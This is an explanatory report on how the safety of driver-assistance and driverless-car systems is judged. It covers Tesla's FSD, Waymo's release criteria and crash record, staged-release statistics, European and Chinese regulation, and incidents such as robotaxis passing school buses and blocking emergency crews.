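Two former Tesla employees who reviewed footage from customers' cars told Reuters about clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognized pedestrians in a crosswalk. Crash counts omit these failures, since each of those drives went into the statistics as miles without a crash. Screens in the office showed the average distance between driver interventions, and one former employee recalled it going up and down like the stock market.

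Customers' interventions predict crashes as poorly as test drivers' takeovers do. Engineers can replay each intervention in a simulator to estimate whether the car would have crashed, which is probably the best use of a supervised fleet's data. But even an accurate simulator can't replay drives on roads where customers never switched the system on. Tesla's driverless robotaxis therefore need a safety record of their own, however many billions of miles its customers have supervised.

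### Keeping the driver attentive

If the driver is part of the safety system, a company can improve safety by improving the driver's performance, most directly by monitoring it. Tesla's current system monitors the driver with a cabin camera, gives escalating warnings, and stops the car if the driver doesn't respond. Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a warning to the driver. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and the percentage covers only the inattention that the system noticed. The Autopilot crashes showed that drivers can pass a monitoring test without watching the road. A better test of the monitoring would compare its results with independent recordings of where drivers were looking.

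Companies are also tempted to relax monitoring as the software improves, which is when drivers most need it. Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla almost felt comfortable letting people text while FSD drove. By May 2026 Tesla had not allowed this, according to Reuters.

Restricting the operating domain addresses the other side of the formula. An assistant that works only on highways in clear weather never attempts the junctions where FSD has run red lights. But a restriction on bad weather works only if the car can detect it, and the glare and fog crashes suggest that FSD sometimes couldn't.

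Naming the system honestly is the least expensive measure. NHTSA observed that "Autopilot" suggests a car in which the driver is not in control, while other companies prefer words such as "assist" or "team". A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. Tesla has since renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The new name is more accurate, but it is uncertain how much it will change behavior. Whatever the system is called, a driver who has gone months without seeing a mistake has learned from experience to trust the car.

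### Rules for driver assistance

International rules build several of these remedies into the approval process. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that control the car while the driver supervises, and the exemptions Tesla has requested indicate how strict it is. Tesla wants FSD to start maneuvers by itself without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as a camera can watch them, and to go ahead even when the monitoring system has detected that the driver is distracted. It also wants FSD to corner harder than the regulation allows and, in some cases, to exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

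The second request is the hardest to defend. Tesla's case for a lower threshold depends on an attentive driver, so it doesn't justify letting a car attempt a risky maneuver after detecting that its driver is distracted. Tesla answers that collisions during lane changes are rare, but that rate is an average over mostly attentive drivers.

The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD under an exemption in April 2026, and four other countries had accepted it by June. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 member states with 65% of the population. Alvarez reports that France rejected the system in its current form in July. Germany's transport minister now supports a fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). The member states may vote on December 15.

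ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a committee, meeting in private, could permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one national approval. The council adds in its letter that EU law would then oblige the Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171. An exemption for one company could therefore lower the threshold for every company. Supporters can fairly reply that the Dutch trial is a staged release, with tens of thousands of users and published collision counts, and that Europe had 19,400 road deaths in 2025.

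In China, where 70% of new passenger cars now have combined driver assistance, a mandatory standard for these systems takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The April draft kept the driver responsible at all times and set requirements for user instructions, driver training, driver monitoring and switching the system off, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. An earlier draft aimed to stop companies from advertising "zero takeover", according to China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*. Nobody knows yet whether these measures reduce crashes, but together they require manufacturers to account for the driver when designing the system.

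### When the human acts first

Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles, because the human drives and the machine brakes only when the human seems to have missed something. Since it almost never acts, drivers have little reason to stop watching the road.

An automatic emergency brake can therefore have a very low reliability threshold for missed emergencies. Suppose drivers have four crashes per million miles that timely braking would prevent, and the brake misses half of them. Its reliability is less than one nine (90%), but it still prevents two crashes per million miles.

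False activations set the tighter limit. If one in 500 gets the car hit from behind, one false activation every 1,000 miles would cancel the benefit. A typical driver would then have about 12 unexplained stops a year, and many drivers would switch the feature off at a much lower rate. At one per 100,000 miles, false braking would cause one crash in 50 million miles, and a typical driver would experience it about once in eight years.

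Tesla's dossier offers some indirect evidence that such features help. Its figures imply that, on non-highway roads, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had between a third and a half as many major collisions per mile as those without. Differences between the drivers or the cars may explain part of that gap.

A supervising driver can do little about false braking. The driver can correct a slow drift out of the lane, but by the time they realize the car has braked for nothing, the car behind may already have hit it. NHTSA's 2024 rule for automatic emergency braking tests for false braking as well as failure to brake. The car has to stop for a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and it must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars.

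## How do companies decide that a system is ready?

A track test can show whether an emergency braking system stops the car for a pedestrian but not for a steel plate. No single test covers everything a driverless car has to do, so its developer must combine many kinds of evidence to decide whether it is ready. The fullest public account of such a decision comes from Waymo, whose *Safe to Deploy* says the company reviews its system before releasing safety-relevant software updates, moving into new areas or changing vehicles.

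### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists Waymo's twelve criteria for these reviews, which fall into four groups.

| What Waymo examines | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Crashes and injuries | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment |
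| Everyday conduct | Compliance with the rules of the road; impeded progress, such as improper stops and stranded cars |
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Handling of known problems | Conservative severity estimates for software bugs; risk management; field safety after release |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, and others measure whether staff have finished their safety work. For example, engineers must assume that each software bug will cause the worst plausible injury, then decide what to do about the bug. Any risk that remains above "very low" after repairs becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The high-severity assessment also tracks how often engineers discover new situations that could badly hurt someone. If they keep finding new ones, their list is probably incomplete.

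Collision avoidance testing compares how the new software and a benchmark handle conflicts that other road users start. One such benchmark is NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver. Each conflict counts for the software if the software does better than the benchmark, against it if it does worse, and as neutral if they do equally well. Engineers total the results for each group of similar conflicts, and each total must reach that group's minimum passing score.

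Suppose the software does better than the benchmark in 30 of 200 conflicts, worse in 10 and equally well in the rest. If every conflict has the same weight, its score is +20. The software could therefore pass even though an attentive human would have handled ten of the conflicts better. Scoring each group separately at least prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad ones with cyclists.

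Predicted collision risk estimates how often the car will crash in ordinary service. Engineers start with collisions and near collisions from testing and earlier operation. Where a safety driver took over, they simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. They add the simulated collisions to the real ones, calculate a rate per million miles for each level of severity, and compare these rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions.

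Suppose test cars drive 2 million miles and have two minor collisions. Simulations of the takeovers add five minor collisions and one serious one. The predicted rate is four collisions per million miles, of which 0.5 are serious. If human drivers on the same streets have ten per million, of which 0.3 are serious, the car looks better overall but worse on serious crashes. However, the serious rate depends on a single simulated crash, so the true figure could be from about 0.01 to 2.8. Waymo therefore also considers how confident it is in the difference from human drivers, whether the software has improved since earlier releases, and how it handles particular types of interaction.

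The simulated crashes are a weak point because engineers have to guess how other people would have reacted. When a car brakes and there is no crash, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had kept going. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive.

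### Three levels of approval

Each criterion has a specialist owner who proposes targets, runs the evaluation and reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, whose members Waymo (2020) describes as executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

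Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use, then agree on minimum benchmarks. No criterion formally outranks the others. The board rarely judges a risk unreasonable because of one failing measure, although single events have blocked entire deployments. It combines the twelve results qualitatively because Waymo has no way to add a cybersecurity weakness, for example, to a predicted crash rate.

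That is reasonable, since any formula would need arbitrary weights. But it lets a board that is eager to launch decide that strong results outweigh a weak one. A firm minimum for each criterion would limit that freedom without requiring a formula.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can look for gaps in Waymo's list of criteria, read its papers on several of its methods, and, after release, compare its crash record with that of human drivers. But without the targets and scores, they can't tell whether a release passed comfortably or barely.

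In *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024), Loba, Graubohm and Maurer complained that Waymo had not disclosed its specific requirements for removing safety drivers or published any release documents. Waymo's 2025 paper explains the procedure but leaves out the numbers.

This matters most at the start, when there is little public driving to examine. By September 2020, shortly before Waymo launched its fully driverless service in Phoenix, its cars had driven 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of those without a human driver. Even with no failures in those 74,000 miles, Waymo could have concluded with 95% confidence only that failures were rarer than one in about 25,000 miles. Waymo therefore had to base its decision on simulation, supervised driving and engineering evidence, most of which only it could see.

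At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the evaluations, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These checks can catch honest mistakes, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to launch.

### Outside reviews of safety cases

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the southern United States, hired an outside firm to review its safety case. The case has 460 claims, according to slides from Aurora (2024). Of these, 239 concern normal driving, 45 concern faults, 57 concern finding and correcting safety problems, and 79 concern misuse and unavoidable events. The other 40 concern whether the company is trustworthy, which would cover a failure like Cruise's concealment of its crash.

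The firm, Edge Case, reviewed Aurora's safety case for three months in 2026. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims it chose itself, and concluded that the case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, but Aurora says he had no role in selecting the project or influencing the findings, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*.

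Such a review can miss unsupported claims because it checks only a sample. If Edge Case had checked a random 60 of the 460 claims and found good evidence for all of them, about 20 of the 460 could still lack it. The review judged Aurora's argument and evidence but did not measure a crash rate. Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June, which is too few to confirm a low rate of serious crashes.

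Like Motional's review by TÜV SÜD, Aurora's was voluntary. A company that expects a bad review can simply not ask for one.

A developer's business partners may be harder to satisfy than the developer itself. In July 2026, after completing its safety case for the new model, Aurora introduced driverless trucks that run without a human observer on board. Its earlier driverless trucks had carried one. The new trucks are made by International. Two other truck makers, PACCAR and Volvo, had not fully approved operation without an observer, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

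A German research project went further and made an outside agency part of the release process. Loba and colleagues describe five stages for the project's four prototypes, from manual driving at about 5 km/h to a public demonstration on a test track. At each stage, developers had to approve their own components. A certification agency then recommended for or against release, and a committee made the decision. The committee had the agency's recommendation in its documents but could overrule it.

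### Staged release as a procedure

Waymo's board decides whether and how to release a system. It can leave difficult conditions, such as dense fog, out of the operating domain. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage and divide the miles among cities, since a level of rain the software can handle may be common in one city and rare in another. New software reaches the fleet gradually, under a written plan, while staff compare its performance with their predictions. If they find a new danger, they can suspend part or all of the service.

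These controls work best if the company decides in advance what would make it stop. Suppose engineers predict two minor crashes per million miles, or one per 500,000-mile stage, and agree to stop if a stage reaches four. A car that matches the prediction would trigger the rule about 2% of the time, while a car that crashes five times as often would trigger it about 73% of the time. The company could also agree to stop after a single event that no competent driver would cause, such as driving on after hitting a person.

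Serious crashes need a different rule, because the aim is to avoid even one. Suppose a fleet has driven 3 million miles without a serious crash. With 95% confidence, its serious-crash rate is no higher than about one per million miles. At that rate, a next stage of 500,000 miles would produce 0.5 serious crashes on average, which means a 39% chance of at least one. The true rate may be far lower. If it is one per 20 million miles, the same stage would produce 0.025 serious crashes on average.

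If the fleet completes the stage without a serious crash, the total rises to 3.5 million miles and the upper bound falls to about 0.86 per million miles. The next stage can be 583,000 miles for the same calculated risk. As long as no serious crash occurs, each stage can be a sixth as long as all the driving before it. The fleet would need 30 such stages to reach the 275 million miles in RAND's easiest test for deaths. A regulator who tolerated only 0.1 expected serious crashes per stage would limit each stage to a thirtieth of past driving.

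### Building confidence from past operation

Aviation offers a precedent for expanding in steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers a new type of airliner that completes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification but may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. The tests cannot justify confidence in all those flights, but they may justify it for the first six months, when only a few airplanes are in service. A safe first six months then helps to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

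*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts this reasoning into mathematical form. Before the car begins operating, engineers state how confident they are that it has no flaw that would ever cause a serious crash. Like the conservative Bayesian method for test driving, this method then assumes the worst case, which is that if the engineers are wrong, the car's crash rate is low enough for it to have survived its past driving by luck but high enough to make a crash likely in the next stage.

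If *P* is the engineers' initial confidence and the next stage is *k* times as long as all past driving, the chance that it will have no serious crash is at least the lowest value of

[*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*^(1 + *k*)] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*]

where *x* is the chance that a flawed car would have completed the past driving without a crash. Nobody knows *x*, so the method tries every value between 0 and 1 and keeps the worst result.

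With 3 million past miles and 500,000 new ones, *k* is one sixth. If the engineers were 50% confident at the start, the chance of a clean stage is at least 96%. The calculation using only the upper bound gave 61%, because it assumed the car was as dangerous as the data allowed and left out the possibility that it was safe.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how much initial confidence is necessary for a 95% chance of a clean next stage.

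| Length of next stage compared with past driving | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One twenty-fifth | 7% |
| One fifth | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

The driving record provides most of the confidence for a short stage but adds almost nothing for a stage 100 times as long as all past driving. For the longer stage, the engineers must have been about 95% confident before they started.

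A growing fleet also uses up the allowance faster. If a company can justify five times as much driving as it has already done, one safe year with a fleet of constant size would justify five more. If the company adds cars at a constant rate, one safe year justifies only about another year and a half. If the fleet keeps doubling at regular intervals, the justified period never gets longer, because the larger fleet uses up each larger allowance just as quickly.

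### When this reasoning fails

Hardly anyone could be confident that a car on public roads has no dangerous flaw. Bishop and colleagues suggest that engineers could instead be confident that its crash rate is low enough to make a crash unlikely during the next stage. If the engineers in the example were 50% confident that the rate was below one in 100 million miles, the chance of completing the stage without a crash would fall only slightly, to about 95%. This approach works for early stages, but over hundreds of millions of miles even that low rate would produce crashes.

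The engineers' confidence may itself be misplaced. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example in which engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it might fail as often as once in 1,000. The overall risk could then be as high as

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 100,000 uses, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so improving the claim to one in 10 billion would barely help. A company launching a new system should therefore put more effort into finding errors in its safety case than into adding nines to its conclusion.

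Past driving is also weaker evidence after the software, the city or the season changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers engineers who begin with 80% confidence in a car and are 90% confident that it will do no worse in a new operating domain than in the old one. After 200 test scenarios in the new domain without a failure, their confidence is 84.4% if they have no record from the old domain. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises it to about 89.9%, but further success in the old domain adds little and cannot replace testing in the new one.

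Poor records can also mislead assessors. If a log shows only that a safety monitor failed four times, assessors can't tell how many of those failures were false alarms and how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions from such data can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to be cautious.

Finally, after one serious crash, the method gives no confidence in the next stage. That is sensible if the crash happens in the first 100,000 miles, but even a safe fleet will eventually have one. By then, a company needs other statistical methods and a plan for what it will do in the meantime.

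### Tesla in Texas and Zoox on fixed routes

Tesla and Zoox have both expanded in stages, but in very different ways. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a human monitor in every car. It was testing empty cars by December, according to Ya Libnan's *Tesla shares close at 2025 high after Musk confirms driverless Robotaxi tests* (2025). The sources for the later steps are Understanding Robots, a robotics website, and Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, which follows the state's vehicle registry.

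| Date | Tesla's robotaxis in Texas |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | A handful of driverless cars, the rest with monitors |
| April 2026 | About 25 driverless cars |
| End of July 2026 | 181 registered cars |
| Early October 2026 | 578 registered cars |
| November 25, 2026 | 1,556 registered cars |

The latest total includes 822 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The rest are Model Ys, some of which may still carry monitors. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys* notes that the registry shows which vehicles Tesla may use as robotaxis but not how many are on the road. In late October, Tesla was using Cybercabs only in Austin, although its robotaxi service also covered Dallas, Houston and parts of Florida.

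Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by July. Even if they had no serious crashes, the rule in the earlier example would allow a next stage of only about 63,000 miles. If all 578 cars registered by early October drove 100 miles a day without monitors, they would cover that distance in about a day. The expansion over the summer must therefore have depended mainly on other evidence, such as simulation and supervised driving. That evidence may be good, but the public can't check it, and a car's record with a human supervisor is weak evidence of how it will drive alone.

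Understanding Robots treats Tesla's decision to expand as a credible signal that the company believes its cars are safe enough, but warns against drawing firm conclusions before there are good crash data. A company's confidence is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because Cruise was also confident enough to carry paying passengers without drivers shortly before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

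Zoox, by contrast, had about 100 of its purpose-built vehicles nationwide in autumn 2026 and has limited where they can go. Its commercial service in Las Vegas runs between fixed destinations, such as hotels and the airport. In San Francisco, people outside an invited group have had to start free rides at a Zoox storefront and choose from about a dozen destinations.

Fixed routes let Zoox test almost every junction its cars will meet, which lowers the risk to the public. But they make a good safety record less informative, because the company may have chosen easy roads. Tesla's larger service areas can reveal more problems, but those problems may hurt people outside the company. A sensible compromise would be to begin with fixed routes and add a few harder ones at each stage, counting the miles on the new routes separately.

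According to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026), a federal exemption lets Zoox charge for rides from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and waives rules on equipment such as mirrors, wipers and manual brake controls. It covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, enough for Zoox to grow its fleet many times over.

NHTSA found that Zoox's vehicle was as safe as one that met the waived rules, but it did not make the same finding about how well the software drives. The agency's head said it still wanted to make sure that the driving system would "operate appropriately" (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles perform. Because an outside body can slow the expansion,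 this arrangement is closer to a true staged release than a company's private plan is.

Texas has less control over the pace. In 2025 it let companies run driverless cars as long as they obeyed traffic law. Commercial operators now need state authorization and must keep an up-to-date list of their vehicles, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Jumps as Cybercabs Hit Texas Robotaxi Roster*.

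### Pressure on the people who approve

Investors reward companies for removing the human observer from their vehicles. Tesla's shares rose 3.5% on the first trading day after Musk confirmed that the company was testing cars with nobody inside. The investment firm ARK attributes about 80% of its estimate of Tesla's value in 2031 to robotaxis. A Morgan Stanley analyst described operating Aurora's trucks without observers as the final significant milestone in proving the technology was ready, according to FreightWaves. A cautious safety board might want to keep the observer for another six months, but investors would see that as a sign that the technology didn't work.

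The people who approve a release may lose money or status by rejecting it, while pedestrians bear much of the risk if they approve an unsafe system. Waymo's practice of setting targets in advance helps, but the same executives approve both the targets and the release. None of this proves that Tesla or Aurora launched too early.

An independent approver could see the confidential targets and scores, require a minimum for each criterion, and hold the company to its mileage caps and stopping rules. It could also compare companies, which is impossible while each sets its own private standard. Common benchmarks would make such comparisons easier, and Levin reports in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that NHTSA is helping to fund a three-year consortium on national standards for the performance and safety of automated vehicles.

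Outside approval has limits too. A regulator may lack the expertise to challenge a company's simulations, and Bishop and colleagues describe "intense pressure" from investment and political interest to authorize these vehicles. A private reviewer has a reason to be lenient if it wants the company to hire it again. Outsiders also can't measure a very low death rate before release any better than the company can.

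An approver could still be useful without measuring that rate. A regulator would choose the approver, and a fee on all developers would fund it. Before each stage, the company would give the approver its targets, the mileage cap and the events that would stop the release. The approver would then check the results and publish whether the company had met its own conditions. The next stage could begin only after the approver had published its finding.

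## What has happened after release?

Whoever approves a release, inside or outside the company, has to predict how the system will behave in public. Researchers can later compare that prediction with what happened. Waymo provides the most evidence because it has carried the public without drivers since 2020 and publishes its cars' mileage. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But much of the trouble they have caused involved no crash, so crash rates don't include it.

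### The Insurance Institute's study

The July 2026 IIHS study is the most thorough outside check on Waymo's crash record. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, described in the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. They removed about a quarter because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or no real crash had happened, as when a parking-gate arm came down on a car. That left 736 crashes.

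The researchers judged from the written descriptions that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of these to the police, counting both "yes" and "maybe" answers. Waymo's cars were in 89 of those 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car. The researchers compared those 64 with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

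| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

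Allowing for chance, the overall reduction could be between 60% and 75%. Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. Chance could explain that difference, but there is no sign that abrupt braking by Waymo's cars causes extra rear-end crashes.

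The 68% depends on the researchers' judgment, because it includes 39 crashes, out of 64, that they had marked "maybe". Without those, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate, so including them was the cautious choice. The injury figure is less cautious, because the reports on seven of the 64 crashes don't establish whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%.

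Other limits matter more. The data end in 2024 and cover less than a fifth of the miles Waymo has now driven. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could have been hurt. The Austin result is based on two crashes, a count consistent with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

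### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers on the same kinds of streets, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. By the same comparison, they had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. That paper found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo has therefore kept its advantage as its mileage grew almost fivefold. In Austin, where it has now driven 21 million miles, it reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the poor Austin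 result in the IIHS study was probably due to chance.

IIHS's 81% and Waymo's 82% for injury crashes both rely on the same federal crash reports and on Waymo's mileage, so they don't independently confirm each other. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone alleged an injury, including minor ones that IIHS left out, and raises the human rate to allow for unreported injury crashes. The percentages are still close because Waymo's rates for its own cars and for human drivers are both about two and a half times IIHS's.

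The two sources disagree most about San Francisco, where IIHS puts the rate for human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Adjusting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes as Waymo does would raise it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since IIHS used an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most.

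Waymo's choice is probably fairer, because crashes are more common in dense districts. With a human rate of 1.9 instead, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the number of injury crashes that Waymo estimates it has avoided across all five cities would fall from 841 to about 440.

Other evidence resolves some of the doubts about the comparison. Empty cars can't explain most of the benefit, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down 82%. The age of other people's cars explains little of the gap. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re and cited by Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

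Neither IIHS nor Waymo has compared crash rates on freeways, the roads from which California barred Waymo's cars in November.

### What can be said about deaths

Waymo's driverless cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by October 2026, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The first crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, killed one person and involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles.

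That September, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, slowed to turn into a parking lot and yielded to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. A motorcycle hit the Waymo's rear corner, according to the company's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the path of another car and died.

The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026 and began much like the Cruise crash of 2023. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that an SUV traveling at about 35 mph hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet away and begun to slow in case he crossed in front of it. It had slowed to about 5 mph when he struck its side, and it stopped immediately. Cruise's car had failed to act on a similar warning and then dragged its victim.

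A fourth person may since have died. On November 16, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

By June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that RAND's easiest test for deaths requires, and they have almost certainly exceeded that distance since. They still have not passed the test, because it allows no deaths, whoever is to blame, and they had been in two fatal crashes by June. A test that allowed two deaths would require 578 million miles.

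RAND's calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change. Waymo combines the results of all its software releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyze, but good results from older releases could hide a dangerous new one. More than half of the miles in Waymo's total were added after September 2025, when it stood at 127 million.

Another problem with the test is that RAND used the national human death rate, which covers rural highways, freeways and city streets together. Waymo advises against using a national average.

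The IIHS data allow a better comparison. On non-freeway roads in the four cities, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six by the end of June, but they were in two. This excludes the Dallas crash, which came later and in a city outside Waymo's five. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. That is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% standard, and the human rate is only a rough match for the streets Waymo uses. Waymo also considers its mileage too low for a statistical conclusion about deaths.

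The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. But two of those three are probably the fatal crashes of 2025. If so, deaths may have fallen by less than serious injuries did, perhaps by two thirds rather than 95%.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurate the reconstructions are, but they help explain why all the known deaths followed another driver's actions. Waymo's cars are probably in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets, but the size of the difference is not yet known.

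### School buses, closed lanes and fire trucks

American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes a Waymo in Atlanta that drove around the front of a stopped bus in 2025 while children were getting off. Waymo issued a recall that December to correct the behavior, but the violations continued, according to Hawkins's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists a Waymo that passed a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, as children were boarding. Austin's school district still saw such violations after several attempts to fix the problem, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*.

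Even the worst outcome of this flaw would barely change the average crash rate. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes in 271 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had also hit ten children beside school buses, the reduction in injury crashes would have been 81% instead of 82%.

A Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing only minor injuries. The child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact. Waymo calculates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison favors the software, but it was drop-off time, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) places the collision 40 feet outside a zone with a 15 mph limit,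 while NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places it inside a school zone.

A repair can fail, as Waymo's did in construction zones. Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway lanes 13 times before the recall in June, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The company had already taken its cars off freeways on May 19. It later resumed freeway service, and on November 5 three of its cars entered a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. These details come from the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), which adds that Waymo suspended commercial freeway trips in every city after California's ban.

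In May, Waymo also recalled 3,791 cars because they could drive onto flooded roads. An earlier software patch had failed to fix the problem.

Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. Dallas Observer (2026) reports that a video showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026. On July 8 the head of the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency called this a functional insufficiency and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and to present their solutions in meetings that month. The letter named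 no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says Waymo was clearly the target.

A patient can die because an ambulance was blocked, even if no vehicles collide. That death would not appear in the federal crash data or in the counts by IIHS and Waymo.

### When cars stop in the wrong place

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 72 of them, someone else ran into the Waymo, and 48 of those were rear-end collisions. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually being too cautious.

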